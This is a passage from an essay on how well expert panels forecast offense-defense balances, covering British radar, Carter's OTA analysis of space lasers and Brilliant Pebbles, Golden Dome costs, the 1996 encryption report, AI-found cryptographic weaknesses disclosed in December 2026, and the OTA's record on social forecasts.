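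Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that they couldn't, but that a plane would reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. That February they detected a bomber about eight miles away. By 1940 a chain of coastal stations could often detect raids from 100 miles, which gave half an hour's warning of bombers flying at 200 miles an hour.

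The warning was useful only because the air force had built a system for acting on it. Radar operators telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff compared them and passed the results to control rooms around the country. Volunteers with binoculars followed the raiders inland, where the coastal radar couldn't detect them. Controllers directed the fighters by radio. The new fighters were about 100 miles an hour faster than most German bombers. The fighters could wait on the ground to save fuel, then fly to wherever the raid was.

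This worked badly at night, because a pilot still had to see the bomber to shoot it down. Fighters with good onboard radar became common only in 1941.

The system probably saved many lives by driving the Germans to bomb at night. *Arithmetic of Stress* reports that day raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton than night raids. But the Air Staff had based its forecast of 50 casualties per ton on night raids. If every raid on the big cities had come by day, the rate might have been between 23 and 30, still far below the forecast.

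Baldwin couldn't have avoided his mistake by studying the evidence more carefully, because he couldn't have known about radar in 1932. The casualty planners could have found most of their errors by checking the original sixteen raids or reading the later report from Barcelona.

Fear of the bomber also helped make Baldwin's forecast wrong, because it led officials to fund air defense research before anyone knew what would work. An expert who saw the 1935 experiment would have been right to call radar defensive for at least a few years, but from 1943 British bombers carried radar sets that helped them find German cities through cloud.

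In 1938, several departments broadly agreed on the casualty forecast because they had all multiplied by a number based on the same 21 tons of bombs. Anyone who checked the forecast by asking each department might have taken their agreement as independent confirmation. The delegates at Geneva were no better at forecasting, but they disagreed so openly that nobody could mistake their answers for settled knowledge.

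## Did official panels judge missile defense and encryption correctly?

The delegates at Geneva had to classify every weapon for every country at once. In the 1980s and 1990s, experts advised Congress on two narrower questions: whether a space-based shield could protect American cities from Soviet missiles, and whether the public should have encryption that the police couldn't read. The experts were very doubtful about the shield and mostly favored the encryption. Both judgments look right so far, though discoveries announced in December 2026 complicate the second.

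### Lasers against missiles

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) commissioned a background paper on lasers and other beam weapons in space from the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense.

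In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". Nobody had built the necessary weapons even in a laboratory, and he admitted he couldn't prove anything about unknown future technology. So he assumed that the lasers would work well and asked how the Soviet Union would respond.

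He first set a standard for success, calling a defense near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons of explosive power, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. The standard was generous, since he estimated that 5 megatons over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

The lasers had to destroy a missile while its engines were still burning, and the engines of missiles at the time burned for three to five minutes. After that, a large missile would release as many as ten warheads and decoys as well. But studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile could finish burning in less than a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. The Soviets could also shield their missiles, attack the satellites, or rely more on bombers and cruise missiles. Carter observed that the Soviets could generally do these things with existing technology, while the United States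 couldn't yet build the defense.

Supporters of missile defense said experts had been wrong before. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger recalled that an admiral had told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and that the engineer Vannevar Bush had doubted anyone could soon build an intercontinental missile. But those experts had misjudged whether or when a weapon would arrive, which Carter wasn't trying to predict. He replied that the engineers who built the bomb and landed people on the moon had faced only natural obstacles, which don't change in response to what engineers do.

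### The cost of one more missile

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out a test for the missile defense program in a speech in Philadelphia. A new defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin", which meant that adding defense had to be cheap enough that the other side had no incentive to add offense. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow 2022) quotes Nitze's worry that a defense that failed the cost requirement could encourage the other side to build more countermeasures.

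In effect, a defense passes the test if its cost-exchange ratio is below 1. This ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel one more unit of attack, divided by what that unit costs the attacker.

Carter had already worked through an example. In one hypothetical system, each laser needed 1.7 seconds to destroy a missile, so it could destroy about 120 during 200 seconds of burning. But satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, and for every laser above the Soviet missile fields, the United States would need 32 in orbit. If the Soviets added 1,000 small missiles in one region, the United States would have to add

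1,000 × 32 / 120 ≈ 270 lasers

Carter put the cost of the missiles at $10 billion to $20 billion. At $15 billion, the United States would break even only if it could build, launch and maintain each laser station for about $56 million, or around $180 million in today's money. If each station cost $1 billion, the defense would cost 18 times as much as the missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a cost of about $100 million for a 60-kilowatt laser weapon for use on Earth. The lasers in Carter's sketch of a complete system had a power of 20 megawatts each, more than 300 times as much.

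As Carter said, the best case for the Soviets is putting all the new missiles in one region. If they spread the missiles out, more satellites would be in range, and the United States would need fewer new satellites. But the Soviets would have chosen where to put the missiles.

He also showed that the ratio depends on what the defender is trying to protect. Suppose the Soviets aim ten warheads at ten missile silos, and the United States only wants to save one silo. It can pick which one to defend at the last moment. The Soviets don't know which it will be, so they have to spread their warheads evenly, and a single interceptor is enough. Suppose instead that the warheads are aimed at ten cities, and the United States wants to save all of them with interceptors that can each cover only one city. The Soviets could send all ten warheads to any city, so every city needs ten interceptors, or 100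 in total. If the Soviets double their warheads, the silo defense needs one more interceptor and the city defense needs another 100. The same interceptor can therefore pass Nitze's test for silos and fail it badly for cities.

Costlow criticizes Nitze's test, noting that Nitze wrote it for systems that existed only in theory. There is also a good argument that the test is too strict, since a $50 million interceptor is worth buying if it stops a $20 million missile from destroying a city. But that argument doesn't answer Nitze's concern that the attacker can build another missile for less than it costs to stop it.

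In a February 1985 note reproduced in the State Department's *22. Editorial Note*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wrote that the Soviets were arguing they would have to build up their missile force if SDI went forward. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a buildup would have been cheap enough to make the threat credible.

### The supporters' calculation

Supporters of SDI did similar arithmetic and got a very different answer. By 1990 the leading idea was Brilliant Pebbles, many small satellites that would each ram a missile. The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that the system would be cost effective at the margin, and they proposed a trial with 100 interceptors for $1 billion.

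Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) checked Canavan and Teller's assumptions in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. Canavan and Teller had allowed 600 seconds for an interceptor to reach the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. That included the time the missile took to release its ten warheads, and nine of them would already be gone by 595 seconds. Russia later used the same rocket to launch satellites, and data from those launches imply that its engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. Even allowing another 100 seconds in which an intercept would still do some good, the limit is about 360 seconds.

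In a simplified calculation, an interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time available for its flight. The area it covers grows with the square of its reach, so halving the reach requires roughly four times as many satellites. The table assumes that missiles take off close together, and that interceptors fly at 6 kilometers a second and start 45 seconds after the missiles do.

| Time available | Interceptor's reach | Satellites needed, compared with the first row |
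|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds (Canavan and Teller's figure) | 3,330 km | 1 |
| 360 seconds (SS-18, corrected) | 1,890 km | 3 |
| 186 seconds (Topol, a smaller Soviet missile) | 850 km | 15 |
| 100 seconds (a missile designed to burn fast) | 330 km | 100 |

The physicist Richard Garwin objected in 1990 that some Soviet missiles already burned for much less time than the SS-18. He estimated that the Topol burned for 180 seconds, and Russian data later showed 186. He also thought the Soviets could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds.

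Canavan and Teller's geometry was fine, and Stein and colleagues used it too. But Canavan and Teller put a wrong number into it, the same kind of mistake as in the British forecast of bombing deaths. Unlike in the British case, an outsider could correct the number by looking up the missile's properties.

### The Pentagon's objections

Pentagon officials said that Carter's paper contained technical errors and asked the OTA to withdraw it. The OTA had outside experts review the paper and kept it in print. Conservatives also questioned whether the office was impartial. The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* warned that political considerations might be influencing the OTA and that the office might have compromised national security. Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review how the office worked.

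The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in its full 1985 assessment that the United States couldn't guarantee its population's survival if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the office had put Carter on the advisory panel.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) went into much more technical detail, especially about software. A program would have to direct thousands of weapons correctly the first time it was used in a war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, the OTA found that the system would likely "suffer a catastrophic failure" on first use. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputes the finding, gives the wording as a "significant probability" of such a failure. A "significant probability" could mean 20 percent or 80 percent,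 so nobody could have checked the forecast even if the United States had built the system.

The public could not check the OTA's views on countermeasures in the same detail. The three chapters of *SDI* on countermeasures and attacks against the defense, which bore most directly on Nitze's test, are almost empty in the public version because the full text stayed classified.

### What the United States built

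The United States never put a laser or an interceptor in orbit to defend against missiles. The Clinton administration canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. The country now has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, intended to stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea. The American Physical Society estimates that the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense over more than 65 years. It finds that no system has been shown to work against a realistic threat from intercontinental missiles, and it expects the current systems' capabilities to remain low for the next 15 years, even against North Korea.

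Carter's main conclusion has therefore held up for more than 40 years, but it deserves only moderate credit as a forecast. It is safe to predict that almost any shield will be imperfect. The Soviet Union also collapsed in 1991, so the race between missiles and lasers that he analyzed never happened. And his paper may have helped bring about the outcome it predicted by giving Congress a reason to be skeptical.

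His more specific claims are better evidence. He said an opponent facing a good defense would turn to other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. The American Physical Society now expects Russian and Chinese forces to include maneuvering warheads and says they may also include nuclear-armed underwater drones, which an anti-missile shield can't stop.

Missile defense can still be useful against conventional rockets. Israel's Iron Dome has shot down thousands of short-range ones. A defense that stops 90 of 100 ordinary rockets heading for a city saves many lives, but if the 100 were nuclear warheads, the ten that got through could still destroy the city.

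### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revived the idea of interceptors in space, in a program now called Golden Dome. A constellation that would have been impractically large in 1984 is now possible. The American Physical Society says commercial companies have cut the cost of reaching low orbit by a factor of 20, and SpaceX's Starlink network has more than 10,000 satellites.

The cost-exchange ratio still heavily favors the attacker. The American Physical Society found that a defender using interceptors that could stop ten North Korean missiles launched together would have to spend about 1,000 times as much as the attacker for each extra missile. It noted that cheaper launches might cut the cost of these interceptors by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold cut would lower the ratio to about 100 to 1.

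The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration's figure is about $185 billion, though it seems to cover a shorter period and perhaps a smaller system. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space* quotes the office's details on the space layer, which would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once. That is about $74 billion per missile, roughly 3,700 times the American Physical Society's estimate of about $20 million for an extra missile.

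That figure is an average cost, while Nitze's test is about the next missile. The figure also leaves out the attacker's spending on warheads, silos and crews. Even if these costs made each missile ten times as expensive, the ratio would still be about 370. Cheaper launches wouldn't help much, since the budget office already assumed a very low launch price and found that launching accounted for less than 5 percent of the layer's cost. The satellites are the main expense, and each one falls out of orbit after about five years. Keeping 7,800 up for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites.

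Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the budget office made several assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. The budget office acknowledges this, because the Pentagon hasn't released its design. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, says he is "pretty convinced" that American industry can solve the technical problems. It may well, but the interceptors would also have to become hundreds of times cheaper to pass Nitze's test.

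The budget office adds that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. This agrees with Carter, though the two assessments share some of their reasoning, since both account for satellites spending most of their time away from the launch sites.

### How a shield can help an attacker

A missile shield can make it safer to attack first, even though it seems purely defensive because it destroys only weapons already launched.

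Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and the second keeps 700 on land and 300 on submarines that the first can't find. If the first country attacks and destroys everything on land, it still has to expect 300 warheads in return, and this deters it. Now suppose the first country builds a shield that can stop 300 warheads. The shield would be nearly worthless if the second country attacked first with all 1,000, because 700 would get through, but it could stop the entire retaliation if the first country attacked first.

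Carter called this "ragged retaliation", because the surviving forces might also be disorganized and would face a fully prepared defense. Both countries might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Reagan had acknowledged the problem in the speech that started the program, saying that defenses paired with offensive weapons could be seen as "fostering an aggressive policy".

Carter did not think this settled the matter. A shield might also protect the victim's missiles on the ground, which would make a first strike less attractive. And a country can retaliate effectively if it plans for this. Whether the shield favors attack or defense depends on who has it, what it covers and how many weapons would survive a first strike.

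The technology could also help attackers more directly. The American Physical Society warns that interceptors in space would be potent weapons against satellites. Carter made the same point about lasers, and thought they were more likely to succeed at destroying satellites than at stopping missiles.

### Two reports on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects people from spies and thieves, but it also hides criminals' messages from the police. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Investigators with legal authority to listen could get a key. The United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which discouraged companies from building it into products they sold worldwide.

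The OTA's 1994 report, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, examined how the country could protect information as more of it moved onto computer networks. It treated encryption as a basic safeguard and urged Congress to take a larger part in a debate that intelligence and law enforcement agencies had dominated. It gave Congress options and did not try to judge whether encryption would do more good than harm.

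The National Research Council did make that judgment in 1996, in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Congress had asked it for a thorough study of encryption policy. The 16-member committee included a former attorney general, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), business executives and leading cryptographers. Kenneth Dam, who had written the note about Soviet threats to build more missiles, chaired it. Thirteen members received classified briefings, and the committee said the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified information.

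The main harm it weighed was that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would be able to hide their communications from police and intelligence agencies. It took this seriously. But it concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm overall, for several reasons:

- Encryption prevents crime as well as hiding it, since it makes it harder to steal trade secrets or break into banks and phone networks.
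- Skilled criminals and foreign governments could get strong encryption whatever American law said, because the methods were public and foreign companies could sell them.
- The government had little experience with holding copies of everyone's keys, so it should test the idea on itself before pushing it on others.
- Police and intelligence agencies would have time to develop other ways to get information.

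The committee recommended that no law stop Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government gradually relax export controls.

The committee's conclusion depended heavily on the second reason. The committee was comparing a world in which nearly everyone has strong encryption with one in which determined criminals have it and most other people don't. That is easier than comparing the first world with one in which no criminal has it.

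### How the encryption judgment turned out

The forecast about commerce was clearly right. The government relaxed most export controls in 2000, and encryption now protects nearly all web traffic. American consumers bought about $1.2 trillion of goods online in 2024, and few would have entered a card number that anyone on the network could read. Online shopping might have grown with weaker encryption too, but theft would have been much easier.

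Criminals have also used encryption heavily, as the committee expected. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, warned that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, spies and terrorists communicate with impunity. By 2019 American courts were reporting hundreds of wiretaps a year that encountered encryption, and investigators couldn't read most of the encrypted messages. The size of the problem is hard to judge, partly because the FBI has overcounted. It said it couldn't open nearly 7,800 locked devices in 2017, then admitted that the true number was much lower, probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

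Police did find other ways to get at encrypted messages, as the committee had hoped. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. By 2023 this had led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran another such network. Most local police departments can't run operations like these, so these methods have helped more with organized crime than with ordinary cases.

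Officials have partly changed their minds as well. In 2024 Chinese hackers gained extensive access to American phone companies' networks, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American cybersecurity officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. The hack is good evidence for the committee's view that access built for the police can also help spies.

Ransomware is the biggest harm that the committee largely missed. It worried mainly about criminals hiding their own messages and files, but a ransomware gang encrypts the victim's files and sells back the key. The idea was available at the time. In May 1996, the same month the committee released its report, Adam Young and Moti Yung presented a paper explaining how an attacker could use public-key encryption for extortion. The analytics company Chainalysis counted more than $1 billion in ransom payments in 2023. The damage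 from disrupted hospitals and businesses was much larger.

Ransomware probably doesn't change the verdict on encryption. A gang needs only a published method and a few lines of code, so export controls and the Clipper chip wouldn't have stopped it. But ransomware does show that a panel can judge the balance between offense and defense correctly and still miss one of the most important ways attackers will use a technology.

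The committee also made a technical mistake. It recommended allowing easy export of products with 56-bit keys, which it thought were good enough for most businesses. In January of that year, seven well-known cryptographers had warned that new systems needed keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits to stay secure for 20 years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

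This was easy to fix because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys but adds almost no work to encrypting a message. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁷², or about 5 billion trillion. The same machine would have needed around 30 billion billion years. By Nitze's test, adding bits to a key is close to an ideal defense.

### The discoveries of December 2026

That arithmetic applies only to an attacker who has to guess. Someone who finds a weakness in the mathematics may be able to skip most of the guessing. If a shortcut halved a key's effective length, a 128-bit key would be only as hard to find as a 64-bit one.

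The AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that tests of unreleased models had led each of them, independently, to discover that some of the cryptographic methods now securing the internet are weaker than people had thought. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there from the start. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

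The government's warnings three days earlier had been less consistent. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal agencies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency also saw no immediate threat.

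The remedy is quantum-safe encryption, also called post-quantum cryptography, which the American standards agency NIST standardized in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Cryptographers designed the standards to resist quantum computers, but they now protect against a different kind of attack that arrived first. The companies had planned to switch in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

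They are trying to use a defender head start, the period when defenders have a capability that attackers don't yet have. But they warned that American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. If another group finds the same weaknesses in two years and a hospital takes five to replace its systems, the hospital is exposed for three years. Replacing the systems also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and may be able to read later.

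The new standards could have weaknesses too. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for a later post-quantum standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many web connections therefore combine an old method with a new one, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

The discoveries don't refute the 1996 judgment, since even imperfect encryption has protected people for 30 years and better methods are ready. But encryption has spread so widely, as the committee wanted, that a serious break would now affect almost everyone.

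### Why these questions were easier than those at Geneva

Carter's question was much better than the one the delegates faced in 1932. He asked whether one country could protect its cities against another country's missiles, and he specified how much damage would count as failure. The delegates had to decide whether a weapon was offensive in general, even though countries had different borders and enemies.

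He also asked what the opponent would do next and estimated what that would cost. Many of the claims at Geneva were about what a weapon could do and did not compare its price with the price of countering it. Looking for countermeasures is especially useful for judging a defense that has to be nearly perfect, because one good countermeasure can defeat it. It is less useful when the defense only has to help on average.

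The encryption committee relied less on calculation. It could calculate how hard a key was to guess, but not how many criminals would use encryption or how much online business would depend on it. It had the advantage of comparing realistic policies. Once it accepted that serious criminals would get encryption anyway, much of the harm was the same under each policy, so it didn't need to predict the amount.

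Independence also helped, though neither panel was free of interests. Reagan's supporters thought the OTA was hostile to his program, and some of the committee's members worked for companies that wanted to use or sell encryption. But members who had spent their careers in intelligence and law enforcement also agreed to the committee's conclusions. At Geneva, by contrast, each expert answered to a government that owned the weapons under discussion.

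The size of the gap between attacker and defender probably mattered most. If a defender has to spend 1,000 times as much as an attacker, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten still correctly identifies which side has the advantage. The experts at Geneva also had sound engineering data, but the gaps there were much smaller, so each delegation could defend the limit that suited it.

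## Did technology assessment offices foresee social effects?

Nobody knows how often technology assessment offices foresaw social effects. Governments have funded technology assessment for more than fifty years, but nobody seems to have gone back through an office's reports and published how many of its forecasts were right. The OTA's work on missile defense held up well, but it addressed a narrow question, and the attacker had an enormous cost advantage. Most assessments address much broader questions, such as how computers will affect office jobs.

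### How the OTA worked

In 1972, Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Members felt outmatched by the White House, which could draw on agencies of experts in arguments over supersonic airliners, missile defense and the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 publications before the office closed in 1995, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

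Blair (1994), one of the office's assistant directors, describes a typical study in *Technology Assessment*. The chair of a congressional committee asked for the study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved it. The staff then chose an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, hired contractors, held workshops, and sent drafts to as many as a hundred reviewers. This took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overhead. The panel didn't have to agree, and Blair says Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible.

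A hundred reviewers are very good at catching factual errors but less good at catching wrong forecasts, because they can't look up what will happen. The routine Blair describes ended with hearings, briefings and publication, and didn't include checking ten years later what had happened.

The office also moved away from early warning. Its second director, Russell Peterson, listed subjects to study before Congress needed the answers. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair recalls that the committee chairs on the board thought this would interfere with the studies they wanted immediately. By 1994 the committees decided almost all of the office's work. It therefore mostly studied questions that politicians were already asking, but a funder with a defense-first strategy needs answers before a technology attracts that much attention.

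### Options instead of predictions

The OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, then decided this had been a mistake. After that it usually set out several options and explained what might follow from each.

Blair gives an example of why this was politically useful. A board member voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and issued a press release the next day criticizing some of its options. He could do both because his vote only certified that the staff had followed the proper process. If the study had included recommendations to Congress, he might have had to choose between blocking it and defending it to his voters.

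But forecasts about policy options are hard to score. Suppose a study predicts what will happen if Congress does nothing, if it regulates an industry, and if it subsidizes a competitor. Congress can only do one of these, so at least two of the three forecasts can't be tested. The third can be tested fairly only if Congress does roughly what the study described. The office's 750 publications therefore contain far fewer testable forecasts than a reader might expect.

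Offering options didn't save the office. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics called its reports slow, costly and sometimes biased, and said other agencies could do the work. Newt Gingrich, who led the Republicans when they took over the House in 1995, said it gave "inadequate and often bad advice". Blair, who is hardly neutral, thinks the main problem was that few ordinary members knew the office, and that closing it let Republicans say they had eliminated an entire agency. A list of the office's forecasts and how they turned out would have helped either side, but neither seems to have had one.

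### What evaluations measured

Evaluations of the European offices have mostly measured influence and the quality of the process. TAMI, a European research project that published its results in 2004, sorted the impact of assessments into raising knowledge, forming attitudes and prompting action. *Parliaments and Technology*, a 2000 book edited by Norman Vig and Herbert Paschen, compared several offices, including the German, Dutch and British ones and the European Parliament's, on how they worked and how parliaments used them. In a 2017 study, British members of Parliament and their staff described how they used research. Reviewers of the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands have also looked at its impact and the quality of its work.

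None of these evaluations produced a success rate for forecasts. A forecast's influence is a poor measure of its accuracy, since the British forecast of bombing deaths was enormously influential but far too high.

The offices can reasonably say in their defense that many of their staff see their job as improving a debate, and that a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If an office warns that a pesticide will kill fish and parliament bans the pesticide, the fish survive and the forecast looks wrong. But an office could avoid most of this problem by recording what it expects to happen if the law stays the same, with a probability and a date. Parliament often leaves the law unchanged, and each time it did, the office could learn from comparing its forecast with what happened.

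### Three reports, checked

A small check of three reports can't replace a proper evaluation, but it gives some idea of what one would find. Two of the reports came out in 1985, long enough ago to check their claims, and cover surveillance and office work, subjects that required the OTA to consider social effects. The third, a 1980s study of electricity, tilts the check in the OTA's favor because Blair, who ran the office's energy program, offers it as a success. Three reports are also far too few to establish an average.

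The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) warned that the law had fallen behind the technology, with existing statutes not clearly protecting calls on cellular or cordless phones and giving e-mail little or no protection at most stages. This was a good description of existing law rather than a forecast. Congress extended the wiretap law to e-mail and cellular calls in 1986, though it left a gap for cordless phones until 1994. The OTA doesn't deserve all the credit, because the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986) records that hearings on the bill began in September 1985, a month before the report came out.

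The report also came close to forecasting a balance between attackers and defenders. It said that anyone with enough time, money and expertise could monitor most electronic communication, so eavesdroppers had the advantage for the time being. Experts thought encryption was the only generally effective countermeasure. It was still too expensive and cumbersome for wide use, but it was getting cheaper and easier. The report was right on both points, though it gave no date for when encryption would become cheap enough.

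The report's scope was a bigger weakness. The OTA asked 142 parts of the federal government about surveillance, and 35 said they used or planned to use technologies such as closed-circuit television and phone taps. But the study was unclassified, so it left out the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The OTA also said nobody knew how much surveillance private companies did. Companies now track people's locations and web browsing on a huge scale.

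The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) predicted that information would become cheaper to collect and use, that organizations would gather more kinds of it, and that many new information services would appear. All three happened. The report also had whole chapters on working from home and on moving office work abroad. These were good subjects to choose in 1985, but including them does not alone count as a forecast.

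Its opening chapter was more cautious about jobs, saying that the number of office jobs would depend largely on how fast productivity rose relative to demand for information. If each worker can do twice as much and demand doubles, the number of jobs stays the same. If demand rises by only half, a quarter of the jobs disappear. The reasoning is sound, but it is consistent with any outcome until someone estimates how much productivity and demand will rise.

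Alan Porter, who had been a consultant on the OTA's study, made that estimate with a Delphi survey, which questions experts anonymously in several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. *A Two‐Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment* (Porter, 1987) reports the result, a modest decline in the office work people would need to do. A National Academies study from the same period found that clerical jobs were still increasing, but more slowly than other jobs. The United States had somewhat more clerical workers in 2000 than in 1985, then lost several million of those jobs over the next two decades, while the number of managers and professionals in offices grew. Porter's forecast was therefore partly right about clerical work but too early, and wrong about office work as a whole. It was still more useful than the OTA's formula because it can be checked against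 what happened.

In the electricity study, the OTA examined whether the power system would break down if Congress let more companies compete to supply it. Many utilities predicted that it would, but the OTA concluded that the system would keep working as long as the government proceeded carefully. Competition expanded a great deal in the 1990s and the system kept working, so the OTA was right. California had rolling blackouts in 2000 and 2001, after it designed its new market badly and traders exploited it. One could count the blackouts against the OTA's forecast or argue that California hadn't taken the care that the forecast assumed.

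| Claim | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption will become cheaper and easier to use | It did | Right, but with no date |
| New digital phone networks will create more opportunities for surveillance | Surveillance grew, mostly through the internet and mobile phones | Right about surveillance, less so about the network |
| Organizations will gather more information and sell new services based on it | They did | Right |
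| Office jobs will depend on productivity and demand | True whatever happened | Can't be scored |
| The power system can cope with competition if the government is careful | It mostly did | Right, with an escape clause |

The OTA's five claims look sensible, and none is clearly wrong. But someone who assumed in 1985 that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that people would use more of it, would have got the first three right without a panel or reviewers. The electricity finding is the best evidence of skill, because well-informed people were predicting the opposite.

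### The GAO and artificial intelligence

After the OTA closed, Congress gave some of its work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal programs. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a larger science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 to 140 analysts.

The GAO's 2018 assessment of AI covered cybersecurity, self-driving vehicles, criminal justice and finance. Later assessments covered AI in medicine and generative AI. In April 2025 the GAO reported that generative AI may displace workers, help spread false information and increase risks to national security. It said definitive statements were difficult to make because the technology is changing quickly and companies don't disclose some important technical details. It then listed policy options, much as the OTA would have.

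This is honest, and probably useful to a member of Congress who is new to the subject. But "may displace workers" would be true whether AI displaced ten thousand people or fifty million. Blair thinks the GAO's assessments lack some of the OTA's strengths, such as its peer review and its access to outside advisers. Bringing back the OTA's process wouldn't solve the problem of speed, because a study of AI that takes 18 to 24 months will describe models that companies have already replaced.

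### What people expected from the telephone

In the 1970s the National Science Foundation paid for several retrospective technology assessments, which are studies of what effects an old technology had and whether anyone foresaw them. The best known is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. He and his colleagues collected predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War from letters, company documents, newspapers and the work of social scientists. They compared these predictions with the telephone's later history, subject by subject, and mostly judged them in words instead of scores.

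The people building the telephone business made the best forecasts. In 1878, when hardly anyone had a telephone, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors from London and described wires connecting homes, shops and factories to a central office, and later connecting one city to another. Pool thought such forecasts succeeded because the people making them understood the technology and had to work out who would pay for it. Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, understood the technology too, but he reasoned from the price of messengers at the time and said in 1878 that Britain had less need of telephones because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

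Unlike most forecasters, Bell could also help make his prediction come true, because he and his partners could build the network he described. A foundation that judges someone else's technology can't do this in the same way. People also remember Bell because his company succeeded, and some founders of failed companies presumably wrote equally confident letters.

Elon University lists many of the social effects Pool found in old predictions. People said the telephone would help democracy, take business from the post office, reduce loneliness, let people move out of cities and bring world peace. Some were right, but the telephone often had opposing effects. It helped people live farther from their work, but it also made skyscrapers practical. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, pointed out that without telephones a tall office building would need so many elevators for messengers that little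 room would be left for offices.

Predictions about crime come closest to the question of whether a technology favors attackers or defenders. Some predicted that the telephone would help criminals, and others that it would help the police. Journalists and reformers thought it would defeat crime, but neither its developers nor experts on law enforcement predicted this. The telephone helped both sides, since victims could call for help and swindlers could reach more victims. A century later, nobody seems to have worked out which side gained more.

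Pool faced this problem generally, because he found surprisingly little good research by historians and social scientists on what the telephone had done to society. Scoring a forecast of a technology's social effects requires knowing what those effects were, and nobody knew this for many of the most interesting predictions. It is much easier to score a forecast of whether a technology will arrive, because anyone can see whether it exists.

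### Why effects are harder to forecast than inventions

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, the historian George Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and expertise helped little, if at all. This is somewhat at odds with Pool's praise for the telephone's developers, but Pool studied one technology that succeeded, so Wise's result is probably the better guide to experts in general.

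Carty's predictions fit Wise's pattern. In 1891 he wrote that telephones without wires were an interesting possibility, which was a good forecast. He also wrote that a world telephone system would make a common language necessary and join everyone on earth in one brotherhood.

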